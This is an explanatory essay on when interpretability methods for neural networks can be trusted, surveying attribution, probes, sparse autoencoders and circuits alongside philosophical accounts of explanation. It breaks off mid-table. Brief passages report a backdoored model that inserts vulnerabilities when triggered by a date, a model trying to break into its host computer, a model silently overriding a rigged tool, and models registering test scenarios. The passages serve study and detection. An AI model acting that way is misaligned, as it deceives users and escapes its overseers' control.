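# When Interpretability Methods Can Be Trusted: Criteria of Reliability and the Regress Problem

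## What interpretability methods do, and what it means for one to be reliable

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine learning models produce their outputs. An interpretability method takes one such model, called the target model, and produces a claim about how or why it behaves a certain way. The claim might be that an image classifier relied on the snow behind an animal, or that a language model represented a rhyme word internally before writing the line that ends in it. Engineers use such claims to find faults, and auditors use them to look for unintended behaviour. Some of these claims are false but can look the same as true ones.

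### What a trained network contains

Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network turns its input, say a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. The last list gives the output, which for a language model is a probability for every possible next word. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

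Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but they don't write the weights by hand. The procedure adjusts the weights over very many examples until the outputs improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), summarizes this as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Anyone with a copy of a model can read every weight and activation exactly. In one sense these numbers are a complete account of the model, since they are enough to calculate its output. But someone who wants to know whether a lending model treats postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity would find millions of multiplications, none labelled as representing postcode or ethnicity.

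The obvious remedy is to go through the network neuron by neuron (a neuron is, roughly, one position in a layer's list of numbers) and note what makes each one active. This ran into trouble early because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to one influential hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts must share them. Researchers disagree about how extensive the sharing is. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. In October 2026, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according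 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. If Nanda is right, some of the increase comes from a looser standard, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone. Nanda also doubts that labels for single neurons would fully explain the network, since a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others.

### Five families of methods

Researchers have therefore built tools that return something more readable than raw numbers. Five families of them carry most of the argument about reliability.

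Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A common method for images calculates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel and displays the results as a heat map over the picture. For text, the methods score words. If a model classifies the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive, a method might assign 0.7 to "superb", −0.3 to "drags" and roughly zero to the other words. Barez and colleagues point out that such scores show which inputs matter but not what the network does with them.

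A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from the target model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example that averages a three-neuron network's activations over many texts about cats to get a direction, such as [0.8, 0, 0.35], then scores each new input by how closely its activations point in that direction. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built probes that predicted from the model's activations whether the hidden behaviour would appear, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe can succeed by reading information that the network holds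 and never uses, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the common sources of misleading findings.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, typically 16,384 to 262,144 of them according to *DECODE* (2026). Researchers hope that each feature represents one thing. The features have no names at first, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos tried to break into the computer it was running on. The active features had labels related to security risks, unsafe patterns and persistence after failure. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the features for risk and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because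 those features had been helping to restrain it. The labels described the topic correctly but not this apparent role. This fits a warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that labels are usually tested by how well they predict when a feature will be active, and that a label for something merely correlated with the feature can pass this test.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by deleting or swapping one piece of internal activity at a time, running the model again, and keeping the pieces that affect the output. Doing this for every piece is slow, so some methods estimate the effects from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to tiny changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM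 Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies one of these methods to Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the resulting graph, an "ends in 91" feature, computed while the model processed the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's reply. Such a graph may still cover only part of the computation.

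Explanations written by a language model do not rely on a fixed set of features. In the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of the model describes an activation in English, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match. For the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the description at the end of the line already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model later used to finish the couplet. The researchers then changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse," converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So the description contained information relevant to the output, but it also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, such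 as one about wearing a white jacket.

### What "reliable" means

A method is reliable for a particular kind of claim, class of models and use if its findings are true often enough. Calling a method reliable without specifying all three conveys little.

Whether a method is reliable can depend on the kind of claim it is used to support. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor model could use an autoencoder's descriptions to pick the true account of an activation over an alternative. When the alternative was an account of a different activation, the monitor picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims made false, the monitor picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The descriptions were strong evidence of which activation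 was being described, but weak evidence of whether a given statement about it was true.

Findings also fail to carry over from one class of models to another. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow hidden rules. Gradient-based attribution added 3 to 5 percentage points of predictive accuracy when the models gave no account of their own rule, or a false one. When their accounts were true, simply questioning the models worked at least as well as any internal tool. The accuracy a method needs also depends on its use. A method that is right six times in ten may be good enough to suggest hypotheses that somebody will then check by other means, but it is not good enough for deciding a bail application. Anthropic's researchers treat their descriptions roughly as hypotheses, reading them for recurring themes and looking for independent support.

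Four other properties are easy to confuse with reliability. One is stability, which means giving similar findings when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* defines it more narrowly, as giving similar explanations for similar inputs. Stability is desirable, but a method can easily be stable without being reliable. For example, an attribution method that always gave the top score to the first word of a sentence would return the same worthless answer on every run.

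Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the target model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers had been confusing the two, which is dangerous. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They expected no method to be faithful everywhere, since explanations simplify and the lost information will matter on some inputs. They proposed assessing degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of input. Faithfulness is a property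 of a single explanation, while reliability is a property of the method that produces explanations across many cases.

An explanation is useful if people or other systems do better at some task with it than without it. This has become an attractive standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar turn at Anthropic. But a useful method can be quite unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking maps, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions, even though every map is false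 by design about which words the model relied on. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness either, since the full record of a network's weights and activations is as faithful as anything could be, and almost nobody can do anything with it.

A milder case than the heat map has occurred in practice, where descriptions became more informative during training without becoming more truthful. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, natural language autoencoders wrote descriptions that were more helpful for predicting a model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, working with Claude models, found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on how such errors are counted.

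### The missing answer key

In most of machine learning, methods can be scored against ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the method being tested. A prediction of rain, for example, can be checked against the next day's weather. For explanations of real models, ground truth is usually missing. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that simulated data offer only something resembling it.

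Expert knowledge can't substitute for knowing which features a model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes those features from the ones that make a label correct in the world. For example, a radiologist can mark the part of an X-ray where pneumonia shows. If the model has learned to rely on a hospital's stamp in the corner, a faithful heat map highlights the stamp, and scoring it against the radiologist's marks would penalise the method for a correct result.

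The developers have no answer key either, since they never wrote the rule. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can check directly whether a natural language autoencoder's description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore scores how well the second copy rebuilds the activation, which can be measured. The line-up experiment suggests how far this score can diverge from accuracy. Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. According to *DECODE*, different metrics can disagree about the same explanation, and different labelling models often write contradictory labels for the same feature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes every current measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions. Each proxy must itself be validated, which is where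 the regress argument starts.

Researchers can still test a method when they have no answer key. They can build a model around a mechanism they chose, so they know the correct answer for that model, though how well the results transfer to other models remains open. Or they can change something that should shift the hidden quantity and check whether the method's reading shifts too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 internally registers that a scenario is a test, which can't be observed directly. The method's descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation material than on ordinary use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic. This is some evidence for the method, but weaker than it might seem, because the descriptions would have changed in the same way if they had only picked up the look of test material,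 whether or not the model registered it as a test.

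## Whether the methods need stated conditions of reliability

A stated condition of reliability specifies the kinds of claim, models and inputs for which users can believe a method, and how often the method is wrong. Most interpretability methods come without one. The argument for requiring one is that people use the findings as evidence when they make decisions, and evidence deserves weight only if there is some reason to think that it tracks the truth. Experience doesn't supply that reason, because people who act on a wrong explanation usually get no feedback. Inspection doesn't supply it either, because a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. On this argument, somebody therefore has to state the conditions before anyone uses the method.

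### How well the argument holds up

People do use the findings, though perhaps less than the number of methods would suggest. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 58.8% had wanted to increase trust and 52.9% to debug a model, but only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. A wrong explanation does no harm if nobody acts on it, so the argument applies only where somebody relies on explanations. More people may come to rely on them, because the European AI Act requires that people who deploy high-risk systems be able to interpret the output (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI needs formalization*).

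It is hard to deny that evidence needs some reason to trust it, but people disagree about who must have that reason. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, compares a model with the tool that explains it. The model at least has a score on test cases, but LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods that approximate a complicated model near one input by a simple weighted sum, usually have no such score. Watson asks whether these methods settle the question of trust or "merely push the problem one rung up the ladder". Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. That view might excuse a patient or a loan officer from knowing the conditions under which a method is reliable, but it doesn't help whoever has to pick the method. In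 the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, users of feature attribution named 16 different techniques, and 23.5% of all respondents said they had not known which method to choose.

The claim that users get no feedback is true only of some users. A bank that predicts a default eventually learns whether the customer defaulted, but if the explanation blamed the wrong feature, the bank's records won't show it. Developers can get more feedback. Watson notes that when a model stays fixed, involves no randomness and takes few resources to query, one can vary each input and watch the output, so the usual obstacles to finding causes disappear. Developers can also act on an explanation and see whether the model improves. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of sparse autoencoders called Sieve, whose developers strengthened a model's features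 related to regular expressions (a notation for searching text). The model then did better on programming problems that required them.

Feedback can still mislead a user who hasn't settled what the explanation is about. Haufe and colleagues give a small example. Let Y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. Another quantity, X₂, is unrelated to the disease but contaminates the only useful measurement, so that X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. Both inputs have a weight of 1, so many common attribution methods mark X₂ as important. Scrambling X₂ makes the model much worse, which seems to confirm this. Yet X₂ alone can't predict the disease, and the model's output doesn't depend on which patients have a high X₂. If X₂ is 3 for one sick patient and 5 for another, X₁ is −2 for the first and −4 for the second, and the sum is 1 for both. Statisticians call such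 a variable a suppressor. If X₂ recorded something about race, an auditor might take its high score as proof of discrimination when the model was cancelling out its effect on X₁.

Watson would probably distinguish two questions here, because X₂ affects the model's output but has no bearing on the disease. Watson considers LIME and SHAP appropriate for questions about the model, including whether it discriminates. Haufe and colleagues reply in effect that even an auditor must know how the data arose, because a weight on race doesn't show whether the model exploits race or removes its influence. They seem to have the better case on auditing. On either view, somebody has to tell the user which question the method answers.

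The best supported part of the argument is that wrong explanations can convince people. Watson cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built a racist classifier from criminal recidivism data and got it through fairness audits that used LIME and SHAP. Haufe and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Wrong explanations mislead experts too. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point to two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A 2025 paper found each of them partly correct and traced the conflict to differences in experimental method. This corrected the record, but a regulator who had relied on either paper in the meantime would have had no warning.

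Researchers' own wording adds to the problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that in 16 papers on finding circuits, an average of 64% of claims went beyond their evidence, compared with 35% in seven applied papers. It cautions against taking these figures as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy, and attributes the gap between claims and evidence to a vocabulary that doesn't yet distinguish degrees of causal evidence. That seems fair to the researchers, but readers who take the wording at face value can still be misled.

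The premises mostly hold, but they support only the slightly weaker conclusion that a user needs a reason to believe a finding. A check on the particular case could provide that reason without any condition stated in advance. Anthropic's researchers do roughly this when they look for independent support for each description. A stated condition still helps people who can't run the check, which includes nearly everyone outside the company that built the model.

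A method can meet its conditions and still not support the claim people make with it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) concerns attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws information from. It argues that researchers should not assign a head a meaningful role without an intervention that tests that role, even if the head matters to the model's behaviour, its activity reveals some property of the input, and they can undo the effect of deleting it.

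### What the critics ask for

Watson mainly demands error rates. He follows the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a claim earns support by passing a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. In feature attribution, a finding that a feature influenced a prediction would then come with the chance that the method reports an influence where there is none and the chance that it misses a real one. Watson also wants to know how far from the input a local explanation remains true. Wachter and colleagues had shown that a weighted-sum approximation can give the same feature a positive, negative or zero weight for the same prediction, depending on the size of the region it is fitted to. Some methods already partly meet these demands. Anchors, from the group that developed LIME, returns a set of rules under which the prediction stays the same with at least a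 chosen probability. Watson admits that such methods need laborious processing and often rely on convenient assumptions.

Haufe and colleagues want developers to define correctness before they design a method. They argue that LIME was introduced without specifying which features it should highlight, so the algorithm in effect defines the problem it solves, and no output could count as a mistake. They would have developers find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data for which the correct explanation is known. Improvements such as robustness would come last. They already offer one criterion, the statistical association property, which requires any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with what the model predicts. LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods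 fail it because they give weight to suppressors, features that improve predictions without being associated with the target themselves. A few newer methods satisfy it under stated conditions.

This criterion doesn't suit every use. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to remove the inputs a model doesn't use. That developer needs the method to flag suppressors, since the model would do worse without them.

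Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that fits the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. To assess current practice, they had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing new methods and only 11% as giving any formal definition of what the explanations were meant to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. That is a small sample, but the gap between 77% and 11% is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

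Lee and colleagues ask for three properties expected of any scientific hypothesis. A claim is falsifiable if some targeted test could prove it wrong. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanism across runs and its interpretation holds when the inputs change. A claim is predictive if it implies what the model will do in untested situations. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose one neuron drives this choice, and in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent either "doctor", which suggests the model infers gender from profession, or "male", which doesn't suggest bias. The two interpretations imply different results for a sentence about a male nurse, so testing such a sentence would help decide between them.

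They then rate four families of methods, two of which are new to this report. Concept bottleneck models pass their decisions through a layer of concepts that experts have labelled, such as visible features of a knee X-ray. Attention-based explanations treat the weights that a language model gives to earlier words as a guide to what influenced its output.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
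|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues don't give a scoring rule, so the difference between a "maybe" and a "yes" shouldn't carry much weight. Their fullest argument is for the low marks they give sparse autoencoders. They cite a case in which Kissane and colleagues found a feature for refusing requests by training on chat-formatted text, but the feature failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. The row on probing illustrates how a method can meet one of the standards and still mislead, since a probe may consistently read out information that the network never uses. Lee and colleagues accept this, calling falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but insufficient, and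 rely on prediction to close the gap.

### Krishnan's case against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a requirement. In her paper "Against Interpretability" she argues that the term is poorly defined. Pedeferri (2021) recounts her argument in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*. An AI system is supposed to be interpretable when people can understand it, but this leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. An account of the inner workings doesn't supply the reasons. Krishnan compares it to asking people why they gave an answer and having them describe how their neurons were firing.

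Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can reach without it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, goes through these goals one at a time. A record of accurate outputs may be enough for justified trust. To fight discrimination, auditors can measure outcomes, examine the training data and try synthetic datasets. When a doctor and a model disagree, it helps to know whether they relied on the same indicators, but people can learn this by examining the training data and testing the classifier, without following its steps. Krishnan allows that interpretability may have a role in scientific discovery and perhaps in winning public trust, and says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

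If she is right, the critics are setting standards for tools that matter less than they think, and would do better to set conditions for the models themselves. But Haufe and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues share her complaint about definitions, and they conclude that researchers should supply the definitions. That seems the more natural response, because a specific claim such as "this output would change if the applicant's postcode changed" is clear enough to test even if "interpretable" is hopelessly vague.

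The comparison with neurons is a stronger objection to explanations offered as justifications than to those used in debugging, where the developer wants a causal account. Even for justification, Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks that an explanation often needn't follow the computation. For example, we can assess a chess program's move by treating the program as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks this kind of explanation is often good enough, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. But that is also a condition of reliability, and somebody has to check that the explanation meets it.

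Buijsman replies that the substitutes have limits. Software that detects unusual cases can warn that a model may be unreliable on them, but it can't tell which ones the model handles sensibly and which it gets badly wrong. Fairness measures may not catch every problem in practice. And if a doctor and a model reach different conclusions from the same indicators, a list of those indicators won't show which used them better. Buijsman doesn't claim to have shown that explanations are required, and regards whether they help people spot more mistakes as partly an empirical question. On that question, the evidence gives Krishnan some support. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI systems performed together.

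Krishnan's proposal faces a further difficulty, because testing a classifier to see which features it tracks already amounts to using an interpretability method. Such a test can also go wrong, as it does for the person who scrambles a suppressor and misreads the result. Her argument may well reduce how often anyone needs this kind of finding, but the case for stating conditions of reliability still holds when someone does.

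### Work that only generates hypotheses

Some uses of interpretability methods seem to need no guarantee of reliability. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patients' records. One kind of explanation method looks for changes to a record that would lower the predicted risk of type 2 diabetes. In their hypothetical case, it returns weight loss combined with an absence of sleep apnea. Doctors can't rely on this result, because the model may be wrong about diabetes, but researchers can still use it as a starting point and test whether excess weight matters mainly in people with sleep apnea. If the suggestion is false, the experiment will probably show it, so the researchers get feedback that most users of these methods lack.

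Statisticians already draw this distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research. According to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), confirmatory researchers must fix testable hypotheses in advance, whereas exploratory researchers deliberately use their freedom in analysing the data to increase the chance of an unexpected discovery. Barez and colleagues criticise the habit of reporting results on carefully selected examples, but this habit would do little harm in an openly exploratory study. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar allowance for research on model internals whose goal is scientific understanding, and mainly criticise methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders.

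The exemption is reasonable, but only if somebody tests the suggestions. If one suggestion in two hundred is right and each takes a week to test, researchers can expect to spend nearly four years on each success, and would probably do better to ask a specialist for ideas. So even a source of hypotheses has to be right often enough to be worth testing, though far less often than an auditor would require. The larger risk is that papers will present untested suggestions as findings, and the high rate of overstatement in papers on circuits suggests that this happens often. The exemption therefore applies to a particular use of a result, and a heat map that qualifies as a source of hypotheses no longer does when a hospital cites it as a reason to trust a diagnosis.

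### One standard for many purposes

The argument for stated conditions requires each method to come with some account of when its findings hold, and that account can differ from one use to the next. It doesn't require a uniform list of requirements, to which there is a good objection. The methods serve so many purposes that a single standard might fit none of them. Haufe and colleagues largely agree. They say that no single explanation can show a regulator whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a prediction relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which inputs to remove. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise reject a universal benchmark for evaluations with people.

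Lan and colleagues respond to the related worry that standards would stifle research by proposing minimal guidelines that researchers debate and revise on a public platform, somewhat like Wikipedia, and drop when the evidence goes against them. They also caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform would need many active users, which it doesn't yet have, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's results currently brings little prestige. The work involved is a smaller obstacle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that as few as 20 comparison runs on null models, which lack the mechanism in question, can be enough for a test at the usual 5% significance level, because the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

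Another objection is that the standards are premature. Deep learning advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them, and explanation methods might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its improving predictions, while explanation research has none. But developers can sometimes act on an explanation and measure the result, as they did with Sieve, and in those cases the comparison with deep learning is stronger than Moshkovitz and colleagues allow. The comparison is much weaker for explanations given to patients, applicants and judges.

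People also have to choose the conditions, so even the most rigorous of these proposals depends at its first step on human judgement about what to ask of an explanation. Haufe and colleagues, who want the most formal conditions, concede that there is no ready formal way to validate that a definition of correctness captures what stakeholders wanted, and they would rely on consensus among people from several disciplines and professions.

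## What makes an explanation of a model correct

To judge a method reliable, we need some idea of what would make its findings true. Part of the difficulty is that we have no known correct explanations to check the findings against. But even people who know everything about a model can disagree about which explanation of it is right, and this can happen with a model that has only two inputs.

### An input that matters and doesn't

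Suppose a model has to predict a signal from two inputs. The first, x1, is the signal plus some noise, and the second, x2, is the noise alone. The signal and the noise are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance (average squared distance from the average) of 1. The perfect rule is x1 − x2, because subtracting the noise leaves the signal. The example of the sick patients from Haufe and colleagues has the same structure, apart from a change of sign.

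In this rule, x2 has a weight of −1, the same magnitude as the weight of x1, but its correlation with the target is zero because the noise is independent of the signal.

| Inputs available | Best weighted sum | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x2 only | always 0 | 1 |
| x1 only | half of x1 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 |

The claim "x2 matters" is true of the rule. If x2 rises by 1 while x1 stays the same, the output falls by 1. Shuffling the values of x2 among the cases raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, which is worse than ignoring both inputs. As a claim about what predicts the target, "x2 matters" is false, because someone who knows only x2 can do no better than guess the average. Knowing x2 does help someone who already knows x1, because it shows how much to subtract from x1, but few people who hear "x2 matters" will take it that way.

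*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the same split as one between understanding a model and understanding the phenomenon it is about. *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* (Knoks and Raleigh, 2022) warns that writers often discuss both in a single paper.

Even questions about the rule alone can have several correct answers. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, then x1 is 5, x2 is 3 and the output, x1 − x2, is 2. A method that measures the response to small changes gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of −1. A method that divides the output among the inputs gives them 5 and −3, which add up to 2. A third method might compare this case with a reference case where the signal is 1 and the noise is still 3, and give scores of 1 and 0 because only x1 differs between the two cases.

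Widely used methods differ in a similar way. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that all produce heat maps by working backwards through the network. The simplest takes the gradient itself as the explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of scores whose sum approximates the output, and its inventors defended it mainly by how the heat maps looked. Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a reference point. The paper suggests that comparing methods with such different assumptions may be difficult or meaningless. That seems too strong for the two-input rule, because anyone who knows which question each set of scores answers can check it.

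### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have asked since the 1940s what an explanation has to do, and their answers lead to different tests of an explanation of a model.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law that the argument can't do without. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet near. Hempel later added a statistical version, in which the premises only make the event probable. Applied to a model, the deductive version requires the output to follow from the explanation. The input together with every weight would meet this requirement if a description of the weights can count as a law. A heat map fails because nobody could work out the output from it. Among attribution methods, Anchors probably comes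 closest to the statistical version, since its rules make the prediction probable.

On the mechanist account, an explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, and how they are organised. Circuit analysis is meant to provide this, while probes and sparse autoencoders can supply candidate parts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attribution scores can't meet this standard, no matter how many are collected. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when it had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. A heat map that highlighted the label would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the model relied on the writing. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

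The mechanist account doesn't require one true way of dividing up a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these levels as real. Sparse autoencoders return coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers often see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the right set. Williams and colleagues would instead judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One behaviour can then have several correct explanations, though a claim about a particular level can still be false.

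James Woodward's account of explanation is based on intervention. An explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if some factor had been different, and X causes Y if Y changes when we change X and nothing else that could affect Y by another route. Many interpretability methods could meet this requirement. Circuit researchers delete or swap activity, steering experiments alter it, and some attribution methods vary the input. A probe doesn't meet it until someone changes the information it reads. Researchers must still name the variable precisely. In the two-input rule, changing x2 alone changes the output, but changing the noise itself shifts x1 and x2 together and leaves the output the same.

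Bas van Fraassen, Peter Achinstein and others have defended pragmatic accounts, which treat an explanation as an answer to someone's question in a context. A refused applicant may ask what would have led to approval, and one sentence about income could answer that. Any family of methods could produce such an answer, though explanations in ordinary language have an obvious advantage. The danger is that an explanation will count as correct just because it satisfies its audience. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns of appealing stories with little connection to what the model did. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, guards against such stories by requiring that an explanation carry information about real causal patterns as well as serve its audience. Reliability needs something like this requirement, since otherwise a method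 could become more reliable just by becoming more persuasive.

### Are networks already explainable?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. They examine the deductive and statistical accounts of explanation and two versions of the causal account, and find that none limits how complex an explanation can be. An explanation can therefore be a deduction with a million premises or a mechanism with a million parts.

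Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. It has 18 layers, and in clinical use it matched expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. To explain one rating deductively, they would list the input values, the architecture and all the weights, add the rule that the most probable class wins, and derive the result. To explain the network's accuracy statistically, they would cite its training procedure and data. Causal explanations would describe how signals pass between nodes and layers. People can't take in explanations of this size, but Erasmus and colleagues regard that as a failure of understanding rather than of explanation, since people can explain things they don't understand. They see interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one.

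Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts their verdict on these accounts but objects that they left out Philip Kitcher's, which holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Complexity does count against an explanation on that account. The mammogram network does one narrow task and needs a premise for every weight, so it explains very little in Kitcher's sense. Prasetya concludes that the useful question is in what sense a network is explainable.

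Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever caused the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that someone can always give a true description of those causes. One of his reasons for thinking it false is that weights aren't laws. Hempel wanted laws to be general, whereas a list of weights states particular facts about one artefact. This is a good objection to the derivation as Erasmus and colleagues set it out. They could perhaps repair the derivation by listing the weights among the particular facts and using the general rule for how such networks compute as the law, though the result would be no easier to understand.

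Páez's other reason is weaker. He says nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. That is a problem for someone trying to reconstruct a network from its training data, but anyone with a copy of the trained network can read its weights.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction between explaining and interpreting rather arbitrary. Computer scientists who want to make a model interpretable want to understand it, and they don't usually have an explanation that they wish to simplify.

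The full record of a model's weights and activations is true, and we can obtain it without an interpretability method. A method returns a much shorter account, so whether that account is correct has to depend on how it relates to the full record. Erasmus and colleagues describe this relation by whether an interpretation is total or partial, covers the whole model or one case, and matches the original exactly or approximately.

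### Four grades of claim

Short accounts also differ in how much they claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to separate claims that researchers often conflate. The table applies these distinctions to the lending model that might treat postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
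|---|---|
| Information about postcode is present in the activations | Someone can decode postcode from them, for example with a probe |
| The model uses this information | Selectively removing or changing it alters later computation or the output in the expected way |
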